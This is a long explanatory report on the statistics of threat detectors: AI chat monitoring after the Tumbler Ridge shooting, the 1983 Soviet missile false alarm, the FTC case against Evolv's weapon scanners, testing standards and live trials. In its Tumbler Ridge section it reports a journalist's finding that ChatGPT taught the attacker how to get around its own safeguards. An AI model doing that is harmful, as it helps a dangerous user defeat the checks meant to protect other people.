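On 10 February 2026, an attacker in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed two relatives at home and six people at a secondary school before killing herself. In a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence on 26 February, OpenAI's vice president of global policy wrote that the company's automated monitoring had flagged the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 (O'Leary, 2026). Staff reviewed and banned the account but did not tell the police because they had not found "credible and imminent planning".

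The software had therefore already flagged this account, and a lower threshold for automated flags would have made no difference. People later applied a separate threshold and decided not to warn anyone. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes these later steps. Trained reviewers read a flagged conversation in context and can dismiss it, ban the user or send the case for a deeper investigation. The company notifies police when it finds an imminent and credible risk to other people.

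The attack came eight months after the reviewers made their judgment in June, so whether they were wrong depends on what they were supposed to detect. They may have judged correctly that the user wasn't planning to attack within days. If they were supposed to identify any user who would go on to kill people, they missed one, but a detector for that would have to predict intentions that the user might not yet have formed.

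After the attacker's name became public, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account. Its existing system for catching banned users who return had missed her. OpenAI gave the account to the police and promised to improve the system. O'Leary's letter does not include the second account's date or contents, so readers cannot tell whether that account contained a clearer warning than the first.

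OpenAI has also loosened its rule for referring users to the police. Reviewers can now refer a user even if the user has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack, and O'Leary wrote that the company would report the June account if it found it today. The timing of this change is unclear. The Decoder's *OpenAI promises Canada tighter safety protocols*, citing the Wall Street Journal, calls the looser criteria a plan, but in the letter O'Leary describes them as already in place and says work on them began several months earlier. If the rule changed before the attack, the most likely reason the account stayed unreported is that nobody went back over old bans.

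Everyone agrees that OpenAI flagged the account and did not call the police, but they dispute whether it should have. *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that British Columbia sued the company in California in September 2026 for failing to warn the police. A journalist who published some of the attacker's conversations that month found that ChatGPT had taught the attacker how to get around its safeguards, according to Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*. Outsiders would need the full record to judge what the reviewers could have known. The province's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce documents about the shooting, but the company is challenging the order, according to *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (The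 Canadian Press, 2026).

### What a lower referral threshold would cost

OpenAI has published one number about its referrals since the change, reporting more than 200 to law enforcement between July and September 2026. It said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that OpenAI did not give the countries, the arrests and charges, the totals for earlier quarters, or the number of users or conversations behind the referrals.

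ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users. If it has 500 million, 200 referrals in the quarter is one for every 2.5 million users, so the false-alarm rate was very low even if every referral was a mistake. But precision could be anything from 0% to 100%, and the detection rate is unknown.

OpenAI supported its claim about disrupting plots with links to two news reports. One is about a cyberstalking case in Florida. The other is about a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. He was released with an electronic bracelet on 13 August after 54 days in custody, which puts his arrest around 20 June. OpenAI must have made that referral before the third quarter began, so it can't be one of the 200. It is also uncertain whether the referral was correct. The man's lawyer denies his guilt and says that OpenAI gave investigators only what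 he typed, without ChatGPT's replies.

How many more attackers would a lower threshold find? Suppose that 50 of 500 million users plan a mass attack in a given year and discuss it with the chatbot, a base rate of one in 10 million. Suppose also that software and reviewers together find 40% of them while referring one harmless user in a million. In the bell-curve model, this takes a d' of 4.5, far better than the weapon scanner's 3.6. Lowering the threshold then has these effects:

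| Harmless users referred | Number of harmless people referred | Planners referred (of 50) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 500 | 20 | 3.8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 5,000 | 29.6 | 0.6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50,000 | 39.1 | 0.08% |

Moving from the first row to the second adds about 470 harmless people for each extra planner. Moving from the second to the third adds about 4,700. If police spend four hours on each referral, that is about 1,900 hours per extra planner for the first move and 19,000 for the second.

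Many people would accept 1,900 hours of police work to stop a massacre, but police won't stop every attacker they hear about. Wrongful referrals can also do more harm than wasting police time. Some of those 470 people might lose their jobs or spend weeks in custody, and an armed visit to a frightened or suicidal person can end in a death. The cost rule can include these harms only if somebody follows up the referrals to measure them.

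The numbers in the table are invented, and nobody knows how many users plan attacks. At its recent pace, OpenAI would make about 800 referrals a year, which falls between the numbers in the first two rows. Its precision may well be higher than in either row, because it also refers threats against a single person, which are much more common than planned massacres.

Milder responses can have lower thresholds. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will soon be able to end a conversation when a user seems fixated on violence. Since July 2026, parents with linked accounts have also received an alert if OpenAI deactivates a teenager's account over violence. Ending a novelist's conversation by mistake does much less harm than sending armed police to question them about a plot. But ending a conversation does little to stop someone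 who already has a gun.

### The Soviet missile alarm of 1983

Tumbler Ridge could suggest that people should act on more alerts. The best-known case for acting on fewer is from the Cold War. On 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite system Oko reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, followed by up to four more. Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel and engineer, was the duty officer at the command centre. He suspected a false alarm and waited for other evidence of an attack, which never came. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for missiles.

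Petrov later gave several reasons for his doubts. He expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, he did not fully trust the new system, and ground radar showed nothing. Each reason plays a different role in Bayes' theorem, as some invented numbers can illustrate.

Suppose the odds of an American attack that night were 1 to 100,000 before the alert, and the system mistakenly reported a handful of missiles on one night in 1,000. If every real attack would set off such a report, the likelihood ratio would be 1,000 and the odds would rise to 1 to 100. But if only one real attack in 100 would begin with so few missiles, in line with Petrov's expectation, the ratio would be 10 and the odds would be 1 to 10,000. If radar, used as a second check, would miss a real attack one time in 20 and detected nothing, the odds would then fall to 1 to 200,000.

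The same sunlight caused all five missile reports, so the later ones added very little evidence to the first. Someone who treated each report as independent evidence could have been misled, because five independent detections would be much more convincing than one.

Different starting odds of an attack would have changed the result. Relations between the two countries were very tense, and less than four weeks earlier a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people. If the odds had started at 1 to 1,000, they would have been 1 to 100 before the radar evidence and 1 to 2,000 after it. Petrov's beliefs about American strategy could also have been wrong. Someone equally sure that an attack would be massive would have been slow to recognise a small one.

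The false alarm itself is well established, but parts of the story around it are contested:

- Many accounts credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war. However, he had no authority to launch missiles, and his superiors might have recognised the error themselves. In 2006, Russia's mission to the United Nations said that neither country would have decided to use nuclear weapons on the basis of a single system.
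- Some accounts say that he disobeyed orders, while others say only that he waited for confirmation before passing on the warning.
- His reasoning is known mainly from interviews he gave years later, after a retired Soviet commander revealed the incident in the 1990s. He wasn't always as confident as the arithmetic above might suggest. In an interview 30 years after the event, he put the odds at 50-50.

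If he really thought the odds were even, that estimate alone can't justify his decision to wait. The better justification would be that wrongly waiting would do less harm than wrongly retaliating. A few minutes' delay would have left less time to respond to a real attack, but retaliating after a false alarm would have started a nuclear war.

### Hindsight and selection by outcome

Petrov and OpenAI's reviewers made similar decisions. An automated system had raised an alert, and they judged the evidence too weak to pass it on as a real threat. Petrov became a hero, while OpenAI is being sued. If the five missiles had been real, people might now cite his theory that a real attack would be massive as a classic example of complacency.

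The outcome of one decision is poor evidence about whether the threshold was right, because even a good threshold for a rare event will miss some events, and a terrible one can go years without causing a disaster. Hindsight makes this harder to see. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found that people who were told how a historical episode ended rated that ending as more likely than people who were not told did.

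O'Leary's assurance that OpenAI would now report the June account has the same weakness, because the company already knew what its owner had done. A fairer test would be to remove the identifying details from the account, mix it with 500 others that OpenAI banned for violence around the same time, and have reviewers who didn't know the outcome apply the new rule to all of them. If they referred the attacker and 400 others, they would have caught her mainly because they referred most of the accounts. Referring only five others would suggest that the rule is much better at distinguishing her account from the rest, though a test with one attacker could not establish a detection rate.

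Journalists are also more likely to report cases with serious consequences. They had reason to investigate Kenwood because police pointed guns at teenagers, and Tumbler Ridge because eight people died, but they have little reason to write about a cancelled alert that nobody acts on or a banned user who never hurts anyone. If two school districts each had one notorious police stop after a false alert, but one district had 300 false alerts and the other 30,000, the news coverage could look the same, even though a false alert was a hundred times more likely to lead to such a stop in the first district.

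Kenwood is the only known case of an armed response to a cancelled alert, out of thousands of alerts, which suggests a rate below one in a thousand. But there may have been others. If a principal at another school overlooked a cancellation and a single officer came, looked around and left, the public probably never heard about it.

Missed events are even more likely to stay hidden. A missed weapon is usually reported only when someone uses it, as in Nashville or in the stabbing at a school with Evolv scanners. If a pupil carries a gun past the cameras and takes it home, there is no incident to report. Known misses are therefore a small and unusually violent sample of all misses.

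Operators choose which successes to publicise, too. Baltimore County officials showed a councilman examples of Omnilert helping to "prevent bad outcomes", but their joint statement describes none of them. OpenAI likewise chose the two news stories it links to. Readers can't tell from such examples whether they are typical.

One case can still disprove a claim that something never happens, and Kenwood shows that cancelling an alert does not always keep the police away. To find out how often police come anyway, the district could check every cancelled alert against police call records, including those after which nobody drew a gun. It could also send staff test alerts, cancel them, and count how many recipients miss the cancellation, as long as no test could bring out armed police.

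## Vendor claims and independent testing standards

A school board choosing a detector has no alerts of its own to audit yet, so it relies on the supplier's figures and any independent tests. Both often leave out details needed to interpret the numbers.

### Three common claims

"99% accurate" can mean at least three things. Suppose 1,000 people enter a school each day and one of them brings a weapon on one school day in every 100, the same base rate as in the scanner example.

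| What the 99% describes | What it means for the school | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Share of weapons detected | One weapon in 100 gets through | The number of false alarms, which could be anywhere from zero to 1,000 a day |
| Share of people classified correctly | About 10 errors a day | Whether the scanner detects any weapons |
| Share of alerts that are correct | At most one false alarm in about 55 school years | How many weapons get through |

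Even a clearly labelled detection rate means little without the threshold at which it was measured. A supplier could truthfully quote the detection rate from a scanner's most sensitive setting and the false-alarm rate from its least sensitive one, even though no single setting achieves both.

A vendor's claim that its scanner "detects all weapons" doesn't specify which weapons the testers carried, where on the body, how many times or at what setting. The claim would also be true of a scanner that alerts on everyone. Counts of successful detections are incomplete too. The Intercept's *AI Tries (and Fails) to Detect Weapons in Schools* (2023) reports that the chief executive of Evolv, whose scanners New York tried in its subway, told investors in late 2022 that the scanners stopped an average of 400 guns a day. That figure doesn't include the guns they missed, so it can't show what share they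 detected.

The same article quotes SoundThinking's "false positive rate" of 0.5% for its gunshot sensors but doesn't give the denominator or explain how the company treats unconfirmed alerts.

"Independently tested" means only that someone other than the supplier did the testing. A buyer also needs to know the result, who paid, who chose the test cases and whether the supplier could change the report. For example, BSI's *Corsight AI is first biometric organization to undergo AI testing service* (2025) announced independent verification that a face recognition company's models were "performing as reported", which is only as informative as the figures the company had reported.

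### The FTC's case against Evolv

In November 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, filed a complaint against Evolv and a proposed settlement on the same day. Evolv's Express scanners were by then in more than 800 schools in 40 states. The FTC alleged that Evolv had made false or unsupported claims that Express would:

- detect all weapons
- ignore harmless items without anyone having to empty their pockets or bags
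- detect weapons faster and more accurately than metal detectors, with fewer false alarms
- cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors.

The first two claims conflict unless the scanner separates weapons from laptops almost perfectly. In its complaint, quoted in NBC Chicago's *FTC finds Evolv 'made false claims,' 'misrepresented' weapons detectors' capabilities*, the FTC said that detection "largely depends on the sensitivity level set by the user" and that higher levels mean more false alarms. According to the digital rights group EFF, the FTC also called the difference between a weapons detector and a metal detector "solely a marketing distinction", since Express responds only to metal. Evolv's chief executive had said that the company had signatures for "all the bombs", but The Intercept reported that the security manager at Oakland's airport, which used the scanners, wrote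 in an internal email that someone could carry a brick of plastic explosive through one without an alert.

The best-known miss happened on 31 October 2022 at Proctor High School in Utica, New York, where a student carried a knife through an Express scanner and stabbed another student. The FTC describes a seven-inch knife, while BBC News' *AI scanner used in hundreds of US schools misses knives* gives its length as more than nine inches, perhaps because one figure is for the blade and the other is for the whole knife.

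Accounts also differ on the scanner's sensitivity setting at the time of the stabbing. According to The Intercept, a police officer had walked through twice with a revolver earlier that month without triggering an alert, and Evolv then told the school to use the highest sensitivity. After that, the scanner flagged a seven-year-old's lunch box as a bomb. According to the FTC, officials raised the sensitivity after the stabbing. If The Intercept's order of events is correct and nobody had lowered the setting again, the scanner missed a large knife at its highest sensitivity.

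### What the 50% was a share of

The FTC said that the higher sensitivity in Utica led to a "50% false alarm rate", but its announcement did not give the denominator. The figure is almost certainly a share of the people scanned, or of the scans. *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) calls it a "false positive rate", which normally means a share of harmless cases.

It is also implausible that the 50% was a share of alerts, because the other half would then have been for real weapons. Gizmodo's *Feds Say Evolv Is Over-Hyping AI Tech in Gun Detectors* reports that the change doubled the rate, so it would have been 25% before, and three in four alerts would have been for real weapons. Nobody has described anything like that in Utica. The superintendent told the BBC that staff later found three knives in the district's other schools, all because somebody reported them,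 not because of a scanner.

Counts from Dorchester County, Maryland, support the same interpretation. Cera and Koppelman's *Schools Stick With Evolv After FTC Action* reports 145,460 scans over seven months, with 33,515 alerts and 123 verified weapons.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms as a share of scans | 33,392 ÷ 145,460 | 23% |
| False alarms as a share of alerts | 33,392 ÷ 33,515 | 99.6% |
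| Precision | 123 ÷ 33,515 | 0.4% |

The 23% is close to Utica's rate before the change. The 0.4% is consistent with results from a pilot in six Baltimore high schools, where the local television station WMAR reported that fewer than 1% of alarms led staff to a real weapon. The false-alarm rate in the New York subway trial was only about 4%, possibly because subway riders carry fewer laptops and binders than pupils do, or because the police used a lower sensitivity setting.

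A scanner that found every weapon but had a 50% false-alarm rate would have a likelihood ratio of only 2. In a school where one person in 100,000 carries a weapon, an alert would raise the chance that the person is armed to one in 50,000. Staff would have to search half the school every morning, and busy staff may not search properly. The Intercept reported that in a California district where false alarms held up the queues, an Evolv manager advised staff to clear the threat and "not figure out what alarmed the system". Such advice can lower the combined detection rate of the scanner and staff, whatever the scanner's own rate.

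Evolv now sells a separate X-ray machine for bags. Evolv says in a brochure that keeping bags out of the walk-through scanner can reduce alerts, which allows a higher sensitivity setting. Adding the X-ray machine is better than only moving the threshold because it provides new information. But visitors have to hand over their bags, one of the steps the original scanner was supposed to eliminate.

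### The settlement and Evolv's reply

A judge approved the settlement on 5 December 2024. The order, attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), allows Evolv to make claims about detection, false alarms, speed, labour costs or test results only if they are not misleading and the company has "competent and reliable evidence" for them. Qualified people must have gathered this evidence objectively, using methods their profession accepts. The order doesn't require Evolv to publish the evidence, so a school may still be unable to check a claim that complies.

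Evolv also had to let some schools cancel contracts they had signed between April 2022 and June 2023. The order excluded schools that had run a pilot of at least 30 days before buying, bought 15 or more units, or added units more than 45 days after first using the scanners. The option covered about 237 of Evolv's 5,323 installed units, according to the company's figures in SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry*. The FTC did not fine Evolv. All five commissioners voted for the settlement, although Holyoak (2024) argued in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* that the FTC had no legal power to create the right to cancel.

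Evolv neither admitted nor denied the allegations. Its interim chief executive said that the agency had not disputed the technology's "fundamental effectiveness" and described the inquiry as being about "past marketing language", according to BBC News' *US regulator says AI scanner 'deceived' users after BBC story*. That description fits the remedy, since the order sets no minimum detection rate and lets Evolv go on selling the scanners, but the complaint also concerned effectiveness. Ferguson's summary of the first count includes the allegation that Express failed to reliably detect guns and knives at average settings. Because the two sides settled, no court decided whether that allegation was true.

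Many customers were satisfied. Cera and Koppelman found that most customers renewed their contracts, and they spoke to school security directors who planned to keep or expand their systems. An investment fund affiliated with their publisher held Evolv shares at the time. One director credited the scanners with preventing any major incident, but most schools without scanners would also have had none. Tests that customers run themselves are better evidence than their satisfaction. A California district had law enforcement professionals carry "every weapon imaginable" through the scanners and was happy with the results, though certain small knives could get through on lighter settings. Other schools can't learn much from that test without knowing the number of passes, the settings and the false-alarm rate.

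### Tests that were less independent than they sounded

Evolv's main public evidence was a 2021 test by the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security (NCS4) at the University of Southern Mississippi. The 25-page public report gave Evolv Express a score of 2.84 out of 3. A 52-page version came out only because the university released it to IPVM, a security research firm, apparently by mistake.

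In the longer version, large knives scored 1.3 out of 3. Express missed them in 10 of 24 walk-throughs (42%), according to BBC News' *Manchester Arena's weapon scanning tech questioned*. With so few trials, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from about 22% to 63%. IPVM's analyst said the scanner never detected certain kinds of knives, so the average also depends on which knives the testers brought. Express detected guns much more reliably, but NBC Chicago reports that it missed micro-compact handguns on two passes, and the watchdog group Truth in Advertising cites a 92% detection rate for certain pistols.

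Evolv called the testers "fully independent" but, according to The Intercept, didn't disclose that it had paid for the research. The FTC alleged that Evolv also helped design the experiment and worked with NCS4 to remove unfavourable findings. The BBC saw a draft in which an Evolv employee had used tracked changes to delete the 1.3 score and the conclusion that "knives were not consistently detected". NCS4 replied that it used tracked changes only to collect feedback and didn't let Evolv edit the report directly. Evolv has said that the public version left out information for security reasons.

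A vendor's influence over the test cases or the published text damages a result's credibility more than its funding does, because the vendor can then get a favourable report even when every number in it is accurate. Funding alone doesn't discredit a result, since manufacturers pay for many kinds of product test.

In a February 2024 press release, Evolv also listed the UK government's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) among the testers that had found Express highly effective. Silicon UK's *AI Security Company Backtracks On UK Testing Claims* reports that the BBC discovered the NPSA doesn't do this kind of testing. Evolv changed its wording to say that a British company, Metrix NDT, had "tested and validated" the system using NPSA standards. Metrix confirmed that it had run tests but said it was "not correct" that it had validated the system, because judging the results was outside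 its remit. A laboratory can follow an official test method and record a poor result, so "tested to government standards" doesn't mean that a product passed.

### IntelliVision and a public ranking

Outsiders had little to compare Evolv's claims with until the longer report came out. A public ranking already existed for IntelliVision, a company whose face recognition software unlocks home security systems. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognition software on large sets of images and publishes each named product's error rates.

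IntelliVision advertised that its software had one of the highest accuracy rates on the market, was trained on "millions" of faces and had "zero gender or racial bias". According to the Federal Register's *IntelliVision Technologies Corp.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024), the software was outside NIST's top hundred, its training images showed about 100,000 people, and its error rates differed substantially by sex and race. The FTC later finalised an order that allows such claims only when competent and reliable testing supports them.

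Even a ranking should be reported with the name of the test. IntelliVision's software missed the top hundred in NIST's one-to-one test, which checks whether two pictures show the same person. In the one-to-many test, which searches for a face in a collection, an earlier IntelliVision product ranked 74th in one category and 95th in another, according to Biometric Update's *IntelliVision censured for misleading biometric accuracy and bias claims by FTC*.

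"Zero bias" was ambiguous too. Ferguson argued that equal error rates are only one way to define an unbiased system, but that a company must have evidence for every reasonable reading of the word if it doesn't define it. The same principle would be useful for "accurate". A supplier that advertised 99% accuracy without explanation would need evidence for all three rows of the first table in this section.

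### How testing regimes compare

Other fields have tested detectors for decades, but their arrangements vary widely.

| Regime | Who chooses the test cases | Who runs or pays for the test | What the public can see | Checks after installation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US airport equipment | Federal government | A federal laboratory runs it | Names of approved products | Covert tests and maintenance checks |
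| European airport equipment | European governments | Approved test centres run it | List of products that meet the standard | Routine checks with test pieces |
| US metal-detector standard | The standard specifies the objects | Usually the manufacturer or a laboratory it hires | The full method, but not necessarily results | Left to the operator |
| NIST face recognition tests | NIST | NIST, free of charge to developers | Error rates for each named product | None |
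| SAFETY Act designation | Mostly the applicant, who submits evidence | Applicant pays for its own tests | Names of designated products | Review at renewal, after five to eight years |
| Medical reporting rules (STARD) | Researchers | The study's funder | Full results and the funder's role | None |

Suppliers are least involved in testing under airport security regimes. In the United States, equipment must meet requirements for detection and false alarms before TSA installs it. In Europe, test centres in several countries use a common evaluation process run by the European Civil Aviation Conference. Airports can therefore buy from a list of products that have passed, although outsiders can't see the required detection rates or how far each product exceeded them.

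A detector that passes a test once may not keep meeting the standard. In 2015 and 2016, the Department of Homeland Security took some explosive-trace detectors and liquid scanners out of airports and tested them in a laboratory. GAO reported in 2019 that some no longer met the detection requirements and that TSA had no process for ensuring that installed equipment continued to meet them. Daily calibration can show that a machine is on and responding to a test piece, but not that it would still detect everything it detected in the laboratory.

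New kinds of weapon can make an old certificate misleading even if the machine hasn't changed. The EU Global Threats programme's *AI-powered Weapons Detection in X-ray and CT Scanning Systems* (2026) notes that customs officers are seizing relatively more gun parts than before, and that 3D-printed parts look different on an X-ray. It recommends updating certification tests with information from gun-trafficking investigators. It also says suppliers' claims for automated weapon detection have so far been difficult to verify independently.

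The National Institute of Justice published the US standard for walk-through metal detectors in 2003. It divides threats into size classes and describes the metal test objects precisely enough for any laboratory to make copies. Buyers can therefore ask two manufacturers for results on the same objects. But a good result shows that a machine can find metal of a given size, whereas AI scanners are supposed to find guns and ignore laptops. Testing whether they do also requires a standard set of laptops, umbrellas and other hard negatives.

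NIST's face recognition tests are the best public model for comparing software. Developers never see the test images. NIST sets each product's threshold to give the same false-match rate and compares how many true matches each misses, so developers can't improve their results by choosing a favorable threshold. The main weakness is that the stored images used in the tests differ from images captured on a crowded street. *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* explains that the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police knew from NIST's results that their algorithm performed well, but still had the UK's National Physical Laboratory test it in operational use.

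Congress passed the SAFETY Act in 2002 to encourage companies to develop anti-terrorism products. Designation under the Act limits what victims can recover from the seller if a product fails during an act of terrorism. The Department of Homeland Security reviews evidence that the product works, so designation is some indication of quality. On a supplier's website, it can look like a performance rating. But the department publishes no detection or false-alarm rates, and a buyer can't use designation to tell which of two products misses fewer guns.

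Medical researchers instead standardised how studies of diagnostic tests are reported. STARD, a checklist last revised in full in 2015, has 30 items. Researchers should report the threshold and whether they set it in advance, the numbers of true and false positives and negatives against a reference test, confidence intervals, missing results and the funders' role. An extension for AI followed in 2025. STARD sets no minimum accuracy, so a study of a very inaccurate test can satisfy every item, but its readers will be able to see that the test is inaccurate.

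### Standards for AI gun detection

As of late 2026, no public standard appears to set both a minimum detection rate and a maximum false-alarm rate for gun-detecting cameras or AI weapon scanners at school entrances. The metal-detector standard covers only part of what the scanners are supposed to do and doesn't apply to cameras. Airport standards are written for airport equipment, and most of their numbers are secret. School boards therefore have less help judging a gun detector than airports have judging a baggage scanner, even though few boards employ anyone who could run their own test.

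Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, though it sets no minimum figure. Suppliers must state in the instructions for use what that level is and how they measured it. These duties were due to apply to most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027. The list includes systems that identify people remotely by their faces, but doesn't clearly include a scanner or camera that looks for weapons without identifying anyone. A European school that buys a gun detector now can't rely on the Act to make the supplier disclose an error rate, and may not be able to after 2027 either.

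### Should miss rates be secret?

Evolv argues that publishing its scanners' weaknesses would give attackers "a blueprint" and make its customers less safe. It says it confidentially tells customers' security professionals about the limitations. In the earlier example of three attack methods, a published table of detection rates would point attackers to method C, which the detector catches only 40% of the time, compared with an average of 87.5%.

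The NCS4 testers recommended "full transparency to potential customers". Marion Oswald of the UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation told the BBC that the public needed more information and more independent evaluation before such scanners came into use. Without that information and evaluation, buyers can't compare products and suppliers have less reason to improve. Schools also can't add a check for method C if they don't know about it. If publication led them to add one that raised the detection rate for C to 90%, even a fully informed attacker would be detected at least 90% of the time, which is better than the average before publication.

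When to publish a weakness depends largely on whether anyone can fix it, and how soon. People who find flaws in software often tell the supplier first and publish after a fix is available. A similar delay would make sense for a badly set threshold that a supplier can change in a week. It would do little good for a scanner that can't sense plastic, because there may never be a fix, and buyers need to know about the weakness before they sign a contract.

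Secrecy is also hard to maintain in a school. The pupils who carried the three other knives in Utica told staff they had walked right through the scanners, so some pupils had discovered the weakness themselves. A supplier with hundreds of school customers has to trust administrators at each one to keep its briefing confidential, while parents and elected board members may hear only the marketing.

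Secrecy is much easier to justify for some figures than for others. A false-alarm rate of 23% hardly helps an attacker, and a school can use it to work out how many staff it will need. An overall miss rate for large knives is more sensitive, and the exact models that go undetected are more sensitive still. The BBC published the 42% figure but withheld the types of knife. A supplier could do the same, and give each serious buyer the complete report under a confidentiality agreement. It could also publish a guaranteed minimum, such as "at least 90% for every type of gun tested", without naming the type that did worst. Medical researchers have an easier choice because publishing a miss rate for tumours doesn't make them harder to detect.

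### What a test report should state

The FTC's order against IntelliVision requires the company to record, for every test, the date, the method, the source and number of images, the number of different people in them, any alterations to the images, and any information that contradicts the results. A school or police force could ask for similar records before it signs a contract. For a detector of rare events, an adequate report states at least the following, with any security-sensitive details in a confidential version for buyers:

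- the version of the hardware and software, the threshold or sensitivity setting, and whether the testers fixed the setting before they saw any results
- what counted as an event, what counted as one case, and how the testers knew whether the event was present
- the numbers of hits, misses, false alarms and correct silences, all at the same setting
- the detection rate for each type of weapon and way of carrying it, including the worst
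- the false-alarm rate for each type of harmless case, such as people with laptops, and for different groups of people if the detector might treat them differently
- where the test cases came from, who chose them, and whether the developers had seen them or trained the software on them
- the number of independent trials and a confidence interval for each rate, with repeated passes of the same weapon identified as repeats
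- whether the rates describe the software alone or the software with staff, and whether the staff knew about the test
- the precision and the number of false alarms a day to expect at the buyer's own site, with the assumed base rate and number of visitors
- any cases the testers excluded, and the results of earlier tests of the same product, including failures
- who designed the test, who paid for it, whether the supplier could see or change the report before publication, and what the public version leaves out
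- which software updates or changes of setting would make the results out of date, and when somebody will next test the detector where it is installed.

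## Trials in live use and the decision to deploy

A test report can show what share of guns a detector finds, but even a complete report can't show whether fewer people will get hurt, which is what a school wants to know. Finding that out takes a trial in live use, and the school then has to weigh the result against what the detector costs.

### Finding events and reducing harm

Finding a gun prevents harm only if its owner would otherwise have used it and doesn't find another way to hurt people. Upper Darby, a school district near Philadelphia, had considered scanners for years and reconsidered them after a pupil brought a gun to its high school in September 2024. According to CBS News, the district has since disciplined pupils for carrying weapons but judged none of those pupils to be a threat. The scanners may still have prevented an injury, since one of the pupils might have used a weapon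 in a fight, but the number of weapons found can't show whether they did.

Detectors can also reduce harm without finding anything, if they lead people to leave their guns at home. Evaluators therefore have to measure harm separately from detections, by comparing people or places that have the detector with others that don't.

### Silent trials

In a silent trial, the detector screens real people and records its alerts, but nobody acts on them. The operator learns how many alerts to expect each day before any alert can lead police to pursue a child. The trial also exposes the detector to the laptops, bags and crowding of the actual building.

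If staff ignore the alerts, nobody learns which ones were correct, and staff may be ignoring a real gun. A school can avoid both problems by running the new detector alongside its existing search. Guards search pupils as usual without seeing the new detector's alerts, and evaluators later compare the two sets of records. The evaluators also have to send in people with test guns to measure the detection rate.

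A recent pilot at Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania came close to this design. The school tried Wi-AI, which looks for concealed guns by measuring how people and the things they carry disturb Wi-Fi signals. Its maker, CurvePoint, installed sensors at five doorways in December 2025, while the school kept its walk-through weapon detectors. TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026) reports that the software had trouble telling weapons from binders, metal water bottles and battery packs. The district had hoped for 95% accuracy, but its superintendent said, "It's not near 95%, I could tell you that much." The school switched the system off and will get a refund. CurvePoint blamed "environmental challenges" and said that Hempfield had been a test site, not an operational deployment.

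The district could have predicted much of the problem before the pilot began. According to Reese (2025), in *Hempfield Area joins Chartiers Valley in piloting AI weapon detector*, CurvePoint's chief executive had reported 95% accuracy and a 4% false positive rate in laboratory tests, and told CBS News that these were "great numbers". If 4% of pupils set off a false alarm, a school with 1,000 pupils would have 40 every morning. If one pupil in 100,000 carried a gun and the software detected 95% of guns, there would be about 4,200 false alarms for each gun found. The software would have been impractical as the school's main protection even if it had worked as well as in the laboratory.

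A silent trial misses problems that appear only when staff respond to alerts. Pinellas County, Florida, tried weapon scanners in its schools in 2026 and ended the trial on 17 April instead of in May as planned. WIOD's *Pinellas Schools End Weapons Detection Program Early* (2026) reports long queues and delays before classes, as well as false alarms from laptops and water bottles. A silent trial would have recorded the false alarms but not the queues. A school therefore still needs a short live trial after a satisfactory silent one.

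### Comparing places with and without a detector

Comparing a place before and after it gets a detector is the simplest way to look for an effect on harm, but it can be badly misleading. Chicago switched off its gunshot sensors in September 2024, and homicides fell by 29% in 2025. Hill and Ludwig (2026) argue that the fall probably reflects national trends. A city that switched sensors on at the same time could have credited them with the same improvement. Cities also tend to buy detectors after an unusually bad year, and an average year usually follows, so harm would usually fall even without the detector.

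A better method compares the change in places that have the detector with the change in places that don't. UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter* found that police response times improved by 2.36 minutes in areas that lost their sensors and by 1.10 minutes in areas that never had any. The difference of 1.26 minutes is an estimate of the effect of removing the sensors. Removal plausibly helped, since officers checking an alert can't answer another call. But the estimate assumes that response times in the two kinds of area would have improved equally if the sensors had stayed. City Journal's *A Weak Justification for Dropping ShotSpotter* objects that the city records response times unreliably and that the analysis uses two different time periods.

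The most careful study of harm in Chicago, *Staggered deployment of gunshot detection technology in Chicago, IL* (Connealy, Piza and colleagues, 2024), used monthly records from 2008 to 2019, covering the years when the city was adding sensors. It compared each police district that received sensors with a mixture of districts that had not yet received them, weighted to have similar crime trends beforehand. Police recovered 11% more guns in the districts with sensors, but the study found no significant effect on fatal shootings, non-fatal shootings, other serious gun crimes or calls to report gunfire.

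The sensors may still have had an effect. The best estimate was a small increase in non-fatal shootings, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 2.3 fewer to 7.6 more per district, so a modest reduction is possible. The results also varied among the eleven stages of the rollout. Fatal shootings rose significantly in three stages, more likely because of other changes in those districts than because of the sensors.

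Connealy and colleagues also review studies of other cities, most of which found no fall in crimes with confirmed victims.

| City | Calls reporting gunfire | Gun violence or violent crime |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago | No significant change | No significant change |
| Kansas City | 22% lower | No change |
| St. Louis | About 30% lower | No reduction |
| Winston-Salem | Not given | 24% lower |
| Cincinnati | 45% lower | 46% fewer serious assaults with a gun |

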